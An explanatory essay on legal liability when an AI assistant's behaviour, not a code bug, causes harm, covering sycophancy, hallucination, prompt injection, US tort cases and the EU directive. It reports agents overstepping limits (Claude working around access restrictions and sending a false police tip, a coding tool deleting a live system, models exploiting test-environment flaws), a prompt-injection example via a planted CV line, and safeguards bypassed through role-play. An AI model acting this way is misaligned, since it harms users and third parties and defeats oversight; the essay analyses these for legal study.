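# Liability when an AI assistant's behaviour, and not a bug in its code, causes harm

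## What is a behavioural flaw, and how does it differ from a bug?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a statistical system trained on a very large amount of text to produce more text. Liability law determines who, if anyone, must compensate a person harmed by an assistant. The hard cases are those in which the code ran as written and the harm came from what the assistant said or did. Most of the lawsuits are in the United States, where claimants rely on tort law (the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract), product liability law and consumer protection law. Many are still undecided.

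An ordinary bug is easier to describe than a behavioural flaw. On 5 December 2025, part of the network of Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for other firms' websites, began returning error pages. The affected customers accounted for about 28 per cent of the web traffic it served. Cloudflare (2025) explained that its engineers had switched off an internal testing tool, and a line of code elsewhere then looked up a record that did not exist. The mistake had gone undetected for years. Engineers reversed the change, and normal service returned about 25 minutes after the errors began. The company published the faulty line and noted that the error did not occur in the newer version of the program, which was written in a stricter programming language.

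*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models with illogical medical requests, such as "explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol". Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly, so they had the information needed to correct the request. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini nonetheless wrote the false comparison in 50 cases out of 50. These models are now old, but the type of failure still matters. A patient who did not know that both names meant the same medicine could have come away with a false belief about its safety, and no engineer could have traced the error to a particular line of code.

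The Cloudflare outage came from a code defect, a specific programming error that someone can find, reproduce and correct. The drug comparisons came from a behavioural flaw, a harmful tendency in how a model responds to a certain kind of input. This tendency comes from the model's training, not from a faulty line of code.

### How training produces behaviour

A model's developer is the company that trains it. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model processes a huge quantity of text and repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet an assistant, and it may respond to a question with more questions.

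Developers then fine-tune the model on curated pairs of instructions and good responses, so that it learns to respond to a request by trying to fulfil it. Preference training comes next, usually with human feedback. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make the kind of response they chose more likely. In the most common version, a separate "reward model" learns to predict people's choices and then scores the assistant's output in place of human raters.

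The last layer is the system prompt, a set of standing written instructions about role, tone and limits that the model receives before the user's words. The deployer writes it, meaning the company that offers the model to users in a product (often the developer itself). The system prompt is additional input that makes some responses more likely than others. The software does not enforce it as a rule, even though it looks like one.

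Nobody writes a command to agree with the user at any stage of training. Training produces a model that assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the software usually chooses among them with some randomness, so the same request can get a sound answer one day and a harmful one the next. A behavioural flaw therefore has a rate, which is the share of inputs of a given kind that get the bad response. By contrast, in the Cloudflare case practically every request that met the conditions failed.

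How often a model shows a behavioural flaw depends heavily on which inputs one counts. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when doing so goes against the facts or the user's interest. One small open model, SmolLM3, abandoned correct factual answers under pressure from the user 42.6 per cent of the time. It sided with the user's stated beliefs on questions of opinion 91.7 per cent of the time, and scored 74.5 per cent on a set of measures of how far it protected a user's self-image when giving advice.

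Researchers disagree about which stage of training causes sycophancy. Many point to human feedback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the mechanism formally. If the people comparing responses favour those that accept the user's premise, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training against that reward makes the model agree more, even with falsehoods. The effect appears when sycophantic responses are over-represented among the high-scoring responses that the model already tends to give. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation on three model families whose developers had released every intermediate version. After instruction fine-tuning but before preference training, the models already showed at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy scores in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2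 percentage points on average.

Both findings can be true, because the condition in the formal result may hold in one company's training data but not in another's. The measured models are also small, at three to eight billion weights, and commercial developers do not publish comparable intermediate versions. Still, the measurements weaken a convenient defence for developers, that sycophancy mostly reflects what users said they liked. If sycophancy is largely in place before preference training, more of it traces back to the developer's own selection of training data, as Yang and colleagues conclude.

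### Four classes of behavioural flaw

**Sycophancy and over-compliance.** Over-compliance means carrying out a request that should have prompted a question or a refusal, as with the drug comparisons. It often occurs alongside sycophancy, a word that may mislead because it suggests a wish to please. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four leading models factual questions along with a user's mistaken belief about the answer. The models shifted towards the mistake about as much when they were told that only a private grader would see the answer as when they were told that the user would. They also followed false claims from other sources, and followed an apparently expert source more readily than the user. At least part of sycophancy, then, is a general tendency to revise answers based on whatever the prompt contains, with too much weight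 on unsupported assertions.

**Obeying planted instructions.** An assistant that reads web pages, emails or files may come across text that someone put there to steer it. Such text is called a prompt injection when the assistant wrongly treats it as an instruction. For example, if a recruiter uses an assistant to screen applications, an applicant might add a line to their CV telling the assistant to approve it. The recruiter has done nothing unusual, and the software has processed the document as designed.

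**Confident falsehood.** Models sometimes make fluent, specific statements that are untrue, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace it to two sources. The first is pretraining, which leads to false statements even when the training text contains no errors. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn, so it cannot work out one it never saw. In a simplified setting, they prove that the rate of false statements after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. For example, if a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong.

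The way tests are scored also encourages models to guess. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. A model with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average by answering, so it should answer only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, that threshold is 75 per cent. Most popular tests set the penalty at zero, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher plain accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores.

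An agent is an assistant that can act through tools, for example by browsing, running programs or submitting forms. It may exceed its task by taking steps that nobody authorised. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one of these cases a version of Claude sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases minimal. A false tip to the police still affects third parties directly, whereas a wrong answer on a screen affects them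 only if someone relies on it.

### Why fixes are partial

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The program expected 20 input fields, but the update supplied 21. Within weeks, CrowdStrike could state in its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) that this scenario was "now incapable of recurring". A developer can seldom say that about a behavioural flaw. A language model's errors emerge from the whole of its training, as Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues observe in *LAAF* (2026), and engineers cannot locate and patch them as they would a bug. Further training lowers the rate of bad responses on the inputs the developer thought to test, and probably on similar ones, but guarantees nothing about other inputs. A security hole in code normally gets an entry in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known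 vulnerabilities, while most behavioural flaws get no such advisory.

Prompt injection is the clearest example of a flaw that may be permanent. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out its position on 8 December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, one of its technical directors. SQL injection is an older attack in which a visitor types text into a form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers learned to prevent it by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation. It receives the deployer's instructions, the user's question and the contents of a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, from which it predicts the next. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions from the right source, or mark outside text as data. Both measures help, but the model still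 has no built-in separation between instructions and data, so the post concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. It advises limiting what an assistant can do if an attack succeeds, and not using language models in systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Opinion on hallucination is more divided. Chaturvedi and colleagues treat it as a property of the way language models generate text, which organisations must manage because it will not go away with time. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom list OpenAI as their employer, attribute it to incentives that the industry could change, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when uncertain. These views are closer than they sound, because the mathematical limits apply to a model that keeps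 answering. A model can avoid false answers by declining, though it then answers fewer questions. Kalai and colleagues measured this trade-off by having four leading models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and withhold the answer if the two attempts disagreed. Every model gave fewer false answers, but also fewer correct ones.

Other repairs have side effects of the same kind. Chen and colleagues further trained GPT-4o-mini on 300 illogical drug requests paired with refusals. Its refusal rate on new requests of this kind about cancer drugs rose from 12% to 100%. But the repaired model complied with only 15 of 20 sensible requests, and a repaired version of the smaller Llama 3 complied with 12 of 20. Twenty requests is a small sample. The researchers consider the balance acceptable because the models explained their refusals, though a user with a valid question might disagree.

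Shapira and colleagues found a similar trade-off between models. Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 21 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. But half of the suggested answers were correct, and Opus also resisted suggestions from a trustworthy source, adopting them only 27 per cent of the time, against 98 per cent for Sonnet. Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy lowered both rates. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that giving in to pressure and responding to real evidence rely on overlapping parts of the network, though the overlap varies between models and tasks, so in some settings a developer can reduce the first with less damage to the second.

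Ordinary training can also reduce one form of a flaw while increasing another. Between pretraining and the final version, SmolLM3's rate of abandoning correct answers fell from 65.9 to 42.6 per cent, while its rate of echoing the user's opinions rose from 71.4 to 91.7 per cent. A developer that tested only for abandoned correct answers would have recorded steady progress. An update can also introduce a flaw that users had barely noticed before, as OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did by making the model conspicuously flattering.

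### Failures that mix both kinds

Real incidents can be hard to classify as either a behavioural flaw or a bug. In December 2025 a cost-tracking service at Amazon's cloud business went down in one region. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* relays a *Financial Times* report that attributed a 13-hour outage to a decision by an AI coding tool. Amazon rejected that account and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", arguing that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action.

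Amazon has an obvious interest in that attribution, but the two explanations are compatible. A tool's decision to delete a live system causes harm only if the tool has permission to delete it, and excessive permissions may cause no harm until something misuses them. Amazon's remedies included requiring a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems, which works whatever the tool's tendencies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports the same combination on a smaller scale. The company's monitors found errors in the set-up of isolated test environments and found that models had made use of those errors, though without compromising any outside system.

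One accident can have both kinds of cause, so the distinction is best applied to each cause separately. A faulty permission setting counts as a code defect for most purposes, because someone can find it, show that it was wrong and correct it. A bad system prompt is harder to classify. A person wrote it and can rewrite it in a minute, but its effect on the model is probabilistic. Behavioural flaws can also be traced to some extent. Yang and colleagues scored training datasets by how strongly they activated the patterns inside a model that accompany sycophancy, and the highest-scoring datasets all consisted of instructions and responses. They caution that such scores do not prove causation, and a ranking of datasets is far less specific than identifying a faulty line of code. Having both kinds of cause can help a claimant, because the permission error may be much easier to prove than the flaw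 in the model.

### Negligence and defective products

Most claims for injury by an assistant begin in tort. Negligence, the most general tort, is liability for failing to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm, and a claimant must establish four things:

- **Duty:** the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
- **Breach:** the defendant's conduct fell short of what a reasonable person or company would have done.
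- **Causation:** the harm would not have happened without the breach, and was not too remote a consequence of it.
- **Damage:** the claimant suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates. Physical injury qualifies; courts usually leave purely financial losses, such as a shop's missed sales during an outage, to the law of contract.

American judges sometimes express breach as a comparison, following Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. With a code defect, the parties usually argue over whether reasonable testing would have caught the error, and B is the burden of that testing. With a behavioural flaw, the developer can often estimate P in advance by running thousands of test conversations, but B includes the loss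 of good answers that a more cautious model would withhold. Even a careful developer releases a model with some failure rate, so one bad response does not establish carelessness. The claimant has to challenge the company's decisions about what to test, what failure rate to accept and what limits to put around the model. Causation is also harder to prove, because an engineer can usually rerun a faulty program and reproduce the failure, whereas a model may answer the same message differently the second time.

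Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product is liable for the injuries the defect causes, however careful it was. Whether an AI assistant counts as a product is contested. Most American courts recognise three kinds of product defect, which the American Law Institute set out in its 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. English and EU law use a single test, which is whether the product is as safe as people are entitled to expect.

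A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its maker's intended design, like a cracked bottle in a sound batch. Software bugs fit this category awkwardly because every copy has the same bug, but a claimant can at least argue that the programmer meant to write something else. A behavioural flaw fits even less well, because every copy of the model is identical and the training process did what its engineers specified. The claimant would have to treat the developer's published description of how the model should behave as the "intended design", and then show that the model departed from it.

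A design defect is a danger built into every unit of a product that, in law, should have been designed out. Under the *Restatement*, the claimant normally has to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer and feasible version that the maker could have sold instead. For a code defect, that version is simply the same program with the line corrected. For a behavioural flaw, it might be a model trained on different data, one that answers "I don't know" more often, or one with fewer permissions, and the defendant will reply with the drawbacks that the experiments above measured. An alternative design is easier to identify for some of the four classes than for others. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* calls overconfidence and obsequiousness "training choices", but says that resistance to prompt injection requires fundamental advances in the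 science. If that is right, a victim of sycophancy can plausibly point to a better-trained model, while a victim of prompt injection will do better to argue that the deployer should have given the assistant less power.

Failure to warn is liability for not telling users about a risk that the maker knew or should have known about. With a bug, the maker often has nothing specific to warn about until someone discovers it, and can then usually remove the danger with a patch. A company that releases an assistant generally knows from its own tests that the assistant will still sometimes be sycophantic, make false statements or take misdirected actions, so what the company told users matters legally from the first day of sale.

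## Is an assistant's behaviour a product, a service or speech?

The law that governs a harmful conversation with a chatbot depends on how the court classifies the chatbot. If it is a product, an injured user can sue in strict liability. If it is a service, the user must instead prove negligence or rely on contract or consumer protection law. If the output is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, the company can resist all of these claims, because the Supreme Court treats an award of damages for speech as a government restriction on it.

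State tort law determines whether an assistant's behaviour is a product or a service, so the answer can differ between Florida and California. Whether its output is protected speech is a federal constitutional question. The categories can overlap. For example, a video game on a disc is a product, and its story is speech. Courts therefore tend to ask which aspect of a product or service caused the harm.

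### Mushroom guides and flight charts

The leading American case on dangerous information is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that product liability law covered the physical book but not the ideas and expression in it. The judges feared that strict liability would deter people from publishing ideas. The negligence claim failed too, because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of its books.

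The same court had reached the opposite result on aeronautical charts. Jeppesen, a company that makes charts for pilots, lost a case in 1981 over a chart of the approach to Las Vegas, which showed two views at different scales but made it easy for pilots to assume the scales were the same. It lost again in *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), after a cargo plane hit a mountain in Alaska and all six crew died. The error was in a landing procedure issued by the government, which Jeppesen had charted accurately, but the court still upheld strict liability.

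The *Winter* judges reconciled the two lines of cases by comparing a chart to a compass, a tool that a person uses directly, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. They also suggested, without deciding the point, that software might be treated like a compass when it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

Within a few minutes, an assistant can write an essay on foraging, which resembles the guide, and tell a user whether a photographed mushroom is safe to eat, which is more like an instrument reading. *Winter* also protected a publisher of other people's work, whereas a developer's own model composes the text. *Brocklesby* is awkward for developers too, because a company that blames errors in its training text is making roughly the argument that Jeppesen lost with.

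### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The most closely read ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in May 2025. Judge Anne Conway was deciding a motion to dismiss, so she assumed that the claimant's unproven allegations were true and asked only whether they would amount to a legal claim.

Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. According to her complaint, he was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app, which lets users talk with chatbots that play characters, was then rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, in exchanges that became romantic and sexual, and also with a "licensed" therapist character. He became withdrawn and quit his basketball team, and his schoolwork suffered. A therapist who did not know about the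 app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. Five days later he found it and asked one of the characters what she would say if he came home to her right now. The reply urged him to do so, and he took his own life moments later.

The defendants were Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's model and rehired the founders. They argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive the characters' messages. Conway held that a company may assert its customers' constitutional rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law that discriminated against young male buyers. But the company also had to show that the messages were speech, and it relied on comparisons with video games and social media, which the First Amendment already protects. Conway answered that the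 company had to show how a chatbot resembles those media. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as dialogue and plot, and the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech.

Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Barrett contrasted an algorithm that carries out its owners' decision to exclude a message with an AI tool that the owners ask to remove "hateful" posts. She asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice if the tool determines what is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like Barrett's second example "at this stage", and was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech. The defendants could raise the point again later, with evidence about how people at the company had shaped the characters.

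The defendants also argued that Character.AI was a service. Conway began with cases about violent video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* in which courts, as in *Winter*, had refused to treat ideas as products. She then turned to *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. The Florida judge in that case held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea in it.

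Garcia objected both to what the characters said, in sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and to the app's design. She alleged that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters stutter and write "uhm" as people do. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". She held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than "ideas or expressions within the app". Every claim went forward except the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

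A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss in a federal court needs special permission to appeal immediately. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, supported the request in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), arguing that early decisions about a new medium shape later law and that delay would chill expression. Conway refused permission in July 2025, and the parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court will review her order. It remains one trial judge's reading of Florida law and does not bind other judges. Law professor Eric Goldman, who is sceptical of such suits, suggested in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on his blog, that interim wins of this kind might be giving claimants false hope.

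Some of Garcia's own lawyers overstated Conway's ruling. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) announced that the outputs "are not protected speech" and that the language model is a product. Conway had left the speech question open and made product status conditional.

### When the words are the harm

Conway's line is easy to apply to a missing age check but much harder to apply to a behavioural flaw, which appears mainly in words. Her remark that the conversations were possible only because of the app's design does not help, because that is true of every sentence a chatbot produces and would leave nothing on the "ideas" side.

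Conway listed the characters' stutters and "uhm"s among the design choices, even though they are text. They look like design because the characters produced them whatever the conversation was about. On that reading, a claimant should be able to describe the defect without referring to any particular message. Sycophancy meets this test because the complaint is that the model tends to agree with users whether they are right, mistaken or delusional. A company can reduce that tendency without taking a position on any idea.

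Confident falsehoods are nearer the boundary between product and speech. A claimant can frame the defect as a general habit of answering when the model should decline. But the injury will come from one false statement, for instance that a certain mushroom is edible, and the defendant will cite *Winter*. That argument is much weaker when an assistant acts as an agent and follows an instruction hidden in an email to forward the user's files, or deletes a database that nobody asked it to touch. The harm then comes from an act and not from an idea that somebody read and believed, so the claim resembles *Brookes* or the flight charts more than any book.

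Conway did not say any of this explicitly, and can also be read more narrowly, as counting only features outside the conversation (age checks, time limits, parental controls) as design. On that reading, product liability would be of little help to someone harmed by a behavioural flaw.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress enacted in 1996, gives online companies a further defence. A court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A person defamed in a Facebook post can therefore sue whoever wrote it, but not Facebook. A company loses this protection if it is responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information, because it then counts as a provider of it.

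A chatbot's reply usually has no outside author. The user wrote the question and millions of people wrote the training text, but none of them wrote the sentence that did the harm. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI which generates poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content and would not be protected by Section 230. His comment is not binding, but National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) also rates the defence as highly unlikely to succeed.

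Developers can reply that a model only recombines what others wrote, and that search engines keep their immunity for the extracts they display. This argument has some force when an assistant accurately quotes a web page that is wrong. It helps less with prompt injection, because the claimant objects that the assistant acted on text a stranger had planted, not that it displayed the text. Courts have also allowed some claims about a service's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and, they alleged, encouraged the reckless driving in which their sons died.

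Section 230 immunity can conflict with the First Amendment defence. To claim the immunity, a company has to maintain that the assistant's words came from someone else, but its free-speech argument is strongest if they express its own choices. It can avoid the conflict by relying only on its users' right to receive the words, as Character Technologies did.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

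In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a case about whether the design of their platforms had addicted and harmed a young user. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that the product liability claims never reached the jury, because the court had held that social media platforms are not products. News reports compared the verdict with the tobacco litigation, and lawyers soon cited it in discussions of chatbots.

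That holding goes back to Judge Carolyn Kuhl's 2023 ruling in the *Social Media Cases*, a large group of similar suits in Los Angeles County Superior Court. According to SCOCAblog, the court reasoned that a platform is not tangible, and that people use platforms too differently for the usual tests of defective design to work. Applying product liability law would be like fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole", whereas negligence could adapt to a new technology. The negligence claims went to trial, and the jury found that the companies had negligently designed and operated their platforms and that this was a substantial factor in the harm (McWaters and Stubblefield, *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, 2026).

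The verdict shows that claimants in chatbot cases can win even if the court decides that a chatbot is not a product. The choice between product and service decides a strict liability claim but not a whole lawsuit, although *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* calls it "dispositive".

The verdict is much less relevant to behavioural flaws. The disputed features, such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications, work the same way whatever the posts contain. A sycophantic chatbot causes harm through its text, so the free-speech defence is harder to overcome. Section 230 is a smaller obstacle, though, because the company's own model wrote the text. A jury's verdict also sets no precedent for other courts. Negligence claims have limits too. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that in November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and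 nuisance claims by four school districts against social media companies.

### The ChatGPT cases in California

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best known of the suits over ChatGPT. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT, which Adam had first used for schoolwork, encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents. They also allege that OpenAI removed safeguards before it released GPT-4o, and that it did nothing when its monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages.

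OpenAI responded in November 2025, calling the death devastating and denying responsibility. It argued that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had got round the safeguards by pretending to be writing a character. It also said that he had broken the terms of service and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, but no jury has heard either side's account.

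Seven more suits followed that November, and the claimants asked the California courts to handle all eight cases together. Five of the eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to the claimants' motion, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The petition alleges that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI tested it inadequately and failed to warn users. The claimants blame ChatGPT's humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, constant availability, habit of prolonging conversations, and memory, which stored intimate details. Sycophancy is the clearest behavioural flaw on that list. Memory and availability are ordinary product features that someone decided to build, so they may fit more easily within Conway's line.

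Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request for coordination on 3 February 2026. There were four more cases by then, so San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) coordinated twelve cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431. OpenAI had supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank, the claimant in one of the newer suits, had opposed it. The order stayed all twelve cases until a trial judge took charge, and in the meantime barred discovery motions and further challenges to the pleadings.

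The proceeding's official title, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", is weak evidence that courts are willing to embrace product liability arguments. The order decided only that the cases were complex and suitable for one judge to manage, and the petition had used a different name, which referred to "psychological harm". McWaters and Stubblefield, whose firm defends companies in such litigation, nevertheless read the title as a sign of that willingness. In the same proceeding, OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software-based service", as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out.

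The proceeding has grown since then, but no reported ruling in it has yet decided whether ChatGPT is a product, whether its output is protected speech, or whether OpenAI is liable to anyone. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the claimants' lead lawyers in August 2026, and lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits, filed in San Francisco on 14 October, which the claimants' lawyers expect to be added to the proceeding.

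A federal court in Florida may be the first to answer part of this question. Three suits there concern a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. One claimant, a widow, alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. In October 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits. It argued that ChatGPT cannot be a product, much less a defective one, and that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The widow has told the court that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

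State governments have avoided much of the dispute. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix, is that OpenAI deceived the public with unfounded claims that its products were safe. A court can decide that charge without classifying the chatbot, because it concerns the company's own statements. Those statements are speech, but the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

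### The arguments over speech

The case for protecting chatbot output as speech starts with its readers, who ask assistants about politics, religion, medicine and sex. If juries could award damages for the answers, developers would train their models to avoid anything sensitive. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls it surprising and unfortunate that comments, answers and questions in plain words might not count as speech. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* says that the First Amendment has for decades barred similar claims against other media.

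Developers can also answer Barrett's question about human choice. Their employees select the examples for fine-tuning, write system prompts and decide what the model should refuse, and those are arguably editorial decisions. But a company that presents its model's manner as deliberate expression comes close to admitting that it designed the manner, and that would help a claimant in a design defect case.

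Claimants can accept that an assistant's output is speech and still argue for liability, because speakers are often liable for harm they cause. If a doctor carelessly tells a patient to take ten times the right dose, the First Amendment is no defence to the malpractice claim, even though the doctor only spoke. Claimants sometimes argue instead that text from a statistical process is not speech. That argument is weaker and unnecessary, and it may be unwise, because it would also let a government ban chatbots' criticism of the government.

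The answer therefore depends largely on whether a conversation is more like a consultation or a book. Months of private, responsive talk with a distressed teenager look much like a consultation, though the assistant has no professional licence or training. OpenAI has a stronger position in the Florida shooting cases if, as it maintains, ChatGPT supplied only factual information, because a library would have supplied the same information.

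### The arguments over product status

Supporters of product status rely on the reasons for strict liability. SCOCAblog traces these to Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court, who argued in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944) that mass production had left buyers unable to judge what they bought, and that manufacturers could anticipate the dangers and insure against them, while injured customers could do neither. SCOCAblog applies this argument to social media, but most of it fits an assistant at least as well. One set of weights serves millions of people, nobody at the company considers the individual user, and the company's own model generates the content. The *Restatement* defines a product as tangible personal property, but it already makes an exception for electricity because people buy and use it much as they do goods.

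Some judges have moved towards this approach. The judge in the parallel federal social media litigation asked whether each challenged feature resembled a tangible product, rather than classifying whole platforms. In *Neville v. Snap*, a case about young people who bought fentanyl through Snapchat, a California judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims proceed.

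One argument against treating an assistant as a product is that it runs on the company's servers and the user never takes possession of anything. Each answer is made for one person, under terms that last as long as the account. Kuhl's practical objection also applies, because it is hard to say what safety an ordinary consumer expects from ChatGPT when one person uses it to debug a program and another to talk through a divorce. *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* adds that the usual inquiry into a safer design may not fit, because no specific programming produces a given output.

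Defendants can also argue that courts have usually treated software as a service. For that reason Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, doubts that strict liability will apply to language models. But the precedent Ayanian cites concerned sales tax on programs delivered on punch cards, not injuries, so the older authority is weaker than defendants suggest. On balance, the case for calling an assistant a product looks strong for the system that a company trains once and distributes to everyone, including its tendencies and safeguards, but weak for any single reply.

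### The European Union's choice

The EU has answered the question by legislation. Its 1985 Product Liability Directive covered movable goods and electricity, and lawyers disagreed about whether that included software. (England's Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented that directive, still refers only to goods and electricity.) Under the new directive, 2024/2853, software is a product. According to its preamble, which mentions AI systems, it makes no difference whether the software sits on the user's device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription service. Calling ChatGPT a "software-based service" would therefore not exempt it from the new rules.

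The directive applies to products that a company places on the EU market or puts into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules, so the argument over whether software is a product will continue for assistants already in use, subject to the directive's provisions on later updates. Only individuals can claim, and they can recover for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. The directive excludes free and open-source software that is developed and supplied outside any commercial activity. It also sets its own test of defect and eases the claimant's burden of proof.

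Even so, European law draws a line similar to the one in *Garcia*. The preamble states that information is not a product, and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The EU's Court of Justice had taken a similar view in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper column advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was not one of a printed newspaper's inherent characteristics.

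The same advice from an assistant would be harder to excuse. The software is made to generate answers, so a tendency to generate dangerous ones is easier to describe as a characteristic of the product. A defendant will still argue that any particular answer is only information, and the directive does not settle which description applies.

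## When does a harmful behaviour count as a defect?

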